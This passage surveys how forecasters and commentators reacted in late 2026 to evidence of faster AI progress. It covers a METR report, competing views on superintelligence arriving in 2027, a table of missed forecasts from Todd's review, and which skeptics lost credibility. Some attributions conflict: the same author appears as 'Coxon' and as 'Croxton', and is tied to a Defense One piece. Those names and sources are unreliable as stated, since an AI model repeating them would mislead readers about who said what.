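The public mood had changed by the fall of 2026. In September Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote in a widely shared post that people at these companies "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Then METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier. The AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match or beat top experts at virtually every cognitive task by the end of 2027. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published by the military news site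 Defense One, Croxton (2026) wrote that experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as the next year.

Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of these changes but worried that some people were overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He put the chance of an AI that could take over AI research that year somewhat below 50%. He also scolded people for changing their minds so late, and asked whether they had really needed "three people from METR" to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying. Waiting was more reasonable than he allows, because the companies profit when people believe in rapid progress, and an outside assessment is therefore better evidence than their own statements.

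Skeptics got a mixed reception. Mowshowitz thought it was clearly a mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 a negligible chance. Williams (2026) was more conciliatory in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, which separates where AI is heading from the speed and scale of the change. A person can accept that AI will do more and more AI research, for example, and still doubt that this will produce superintelligence within a few years or transform the economy soon afterwards. This position is compatible with skepticism like Erdil's, but not with dismissing the whole idea as fraud.

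Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely endorsed METR's findings on how much AI speeds up AI research, then gave the most specific reply to the new forecasts. METR's report contains no evidence about the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that beats experts at everything. People with long timelines mostly doubt this step, because it may require data from outside AI research.

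Two people could take the same report equally seriously and still change their forecasts by very different amounts. Suppose both raise their estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 from 20% to 50% after reading it. One thinks such automation would have an 80% chance of leading to superintelligence within the year, and the other thinks 10%. The first person's estimate of the chance of superintelligence in 2027 then rises from 16% to 40%, and the second's from 2% to 5%.

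### Whether the skeptics deserved to lose credibility

Todd's October 2026 review is the main support for the view that doubters have been wrong and deserve less attention. He compared numerical forecasts, many of them from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, with what had happened since. He included his own forecasts, several of which underestimated the pace of progress.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
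|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
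| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd traces many of his errors to one choice. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether this would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. Other forecasters may have reasoned the same way, in which case the misses in the table are largely one mistake repeated.

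The forecasts are also more about benchmarks and revenue than the quality of AI's work. They were far off on the two tests but much closer on the use of AI at work, where the result was within the range Todd had considered likely.

He thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic, but he gives them a generous margin. He says a reader would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18, so a prediction can be off by a factor of three and still count as nearly right. With the same margin in the other direction, AGI could arrive in early 2029 without discrediting Karpathy's prediction of ten years. Musk predicted AGI by the end of 2026, and in December, with a few weeks left, few people thought it had arrived.

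The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, by contrast lists only predictions of fast AI progress that have failed or are still open. They include the 1965 prediction by Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, that within 20 years machines would do any work a man can do, and Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction of a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Because of this selection, the site can't show how often optimists are right or pessimists are wrong. Its oldest entries also concern methods that have little in common with language models, so while they are a reason to distrust confident dates, Todd's results are much better evidence about the present technology.

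Todd did not score the industry skeptics as a group, and most of them gave dates that are still years away. Some critics made predictions that have already failed. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee AI's progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus deserved to lose credibility over that. LeCun deserved to lose some for his 2024 forecast that planning and reasoning would need a very different design, and Karpathy for his low opinion of coding agents, which he revised within months. But these errors are not evidence about robots or about whether an agent can hold an ordinary job, and skeptics who made them may still be right about both.
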